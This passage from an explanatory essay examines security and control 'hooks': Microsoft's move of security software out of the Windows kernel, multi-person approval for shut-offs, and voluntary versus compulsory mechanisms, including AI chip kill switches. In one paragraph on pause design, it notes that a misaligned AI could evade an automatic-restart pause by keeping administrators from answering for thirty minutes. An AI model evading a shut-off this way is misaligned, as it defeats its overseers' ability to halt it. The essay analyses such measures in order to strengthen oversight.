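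It is too early to judge the results. Bitdefender and Sophos planned their first products on the platform for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned to add Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike's technology chief called the platform a way to "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel, which suggests some of Falcon's code will stay there and could still crash a machine. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told CIO Dive in March 2026 that a mixture was the most likely outcome.

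Moving security software out of the kernel also has security drawbacks. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist, told CIO Dive that kernel software can stop a malicious program before it does anything, while software outside the kernel is notified only afterwards. The finished platform lets products block events, which may partly solve this problem. Another consultant, Jeff Tang, warned that security software outside the kernel has no more power than the malware it fights, which makes it easier to switch off. Criminals already use tools that switch off security software.

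The move mainly limits the damage from mistakes. An intruder who took over a vendor's release system could still reach all of the vendor's customers, and perhaps make Windows block programs they depend on. Products that used to rely on their own kernel code will also share Microsoft's. One well-tested platform is probably safer than dozens of separate drivers, but a flaw in it could affect many vendors' customers at once.

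### When the attack is faster than the approval

Requiring three people and an offline key makes a shut-off hard to steal but slow to use, and an escrow agent with a two-hour deadline has the same problem. Meanwhile, attacks are speeding up. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may use AI to develop exploits within hours and to target many victims at once. Security companies are responding with faster hooks. In November 2026 CrowdStrike introduced an "AI Kill Switch", which it describes as giving quick control over access to AI models.

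Approval by several people need not be very slow. If each of three administrators has a 90 percent chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance that at least two do is about 97 percent, and the chance that all three do is 73 percent. At three in the morning, when each might have only a 50 percent chance, those figures fall to 50 percent for two and 12.5 percent for all three. Approval is often not the slowest step. OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs in July 2026 more than five hours after the first alert that day, so a ten-minute wait for a second approver would have added little to the delay.

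A better compromise is to require stricter approval for commands that are harder to undo. Any one of the three administrators could pause a group of machines for thirty minutes, two would have to agree to extend the pause, and wiping the machines would also require an offline key. With the same independent 1 percent risks, an intruder would have about a 3 percent chance each year of being able to pause the machines, but only a 0.03 percent chance of being able to extend the pause.

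The system would need a limit on repeated pauses, or a thief with one stolen account could pause it again every half hour. The automatic restart is also a weakness, because a misaligned AI would only have to keep the other administrators from answering for thirty minutes. If the pause lasted until two people agreed to end it, the AI could not wait it out, but one stolen account could cause a long outage. A research lab might accept that risk to stop a dangerous model, but a hospital probably could not, since even a short pause might harm patients.

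The official joint guidance likewise advises organisations to classify agents' actions partly by how reversible they are, and to require human approval where mistakes would do serious harm. After the OpenAI incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for approval points and for ways to halt agents and reverse their actions. Neither document reports a trial of these measures, so both offer expert judgement rather than evidence of how much risk the measures remove.

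Acting first and checking afterwards is a reasonable compromise for some defensive hooks, but it is much harder to justify for access to private messages through key escrow, because nobody can undo the theft of a message.

### Voluntary and compulsory hooks

A company can usually repair a voluntary hook as soon as it finds a problem. CrowdStrike published its full analysis on 6 August 2024, eighteen days after the outage, and had already changed its tests and release system. A company that keeps a hook under a legal order may have to consult officials first, or risk a penalty if they disagree about the repair.

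Mandatory rules can also make hooks safer. Microsoft said after the outage that it would require security companies to release their updates gradually, according to CIO Dive. Without such a rule, a vendor that skips gradual release can advertise faster protection, and customers cannot easily check how it tests its updates. The rule removes that advantage, but it covers only how to use a hook safely and does not force anyone to install one.

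Mandates tend to reduce variety if they prescribe one design. A law can avoid this by setting a goal and leaving the method open, as the proposed Chip Security Act does by accepting an inspection in place of an electronic location check. A free market does not guarantee variety either. Many organisations chose CrowdStrike without a general law requiring it, and about a dozen companies hold most of the market for Windows security software, according to CIO Dive.

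The clearest difference is that an owner can uninstall a voluntary product, while a compulsory hook stays until officials or legislators withdraw the duty. Even a duty with a different purpose can make a hook harder to remove. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* suggests that a 2009 regulation may have played a role in the CrowdStrike failure. That year Microsoft promised the European Commission that rival security companies would get the same access to Windows as its own products. The promise made it difficult for Microsoft to shut rivals out of the kernel while keeping its own software there, though it did not require that the access be in the kernel. The new platform offers a way around this, and Microsoft plans to preview its own Defender antivirus on it in early 2027.

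A legal right to remove a compulsory hook would give it some of the flexibility of a voluntary one. Canada's Bill C-22 grants part of this right by letting providers refuse to create a systemic vulnerability, but a provider that misjudges the law risks daily penalties. A stronger version would let the provider suspend the hook immediately and notify the regulator. Independent engineers would then review the decision within a fixed time, and the provider would face no penalty for an honest mistake. Officials would lose access during the review, and a provider that disliked the hook might report doubtful flaws to get rid of it.

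If AI chips had a compulsory shut-off, the chip's owner should not hold this right, because the owner may be the person it is meant to stop. The chip's maker could hold the right instead, but might not want to tell foreign customers, or the government that ordered the hook, that its chips had a dangerous flaw.
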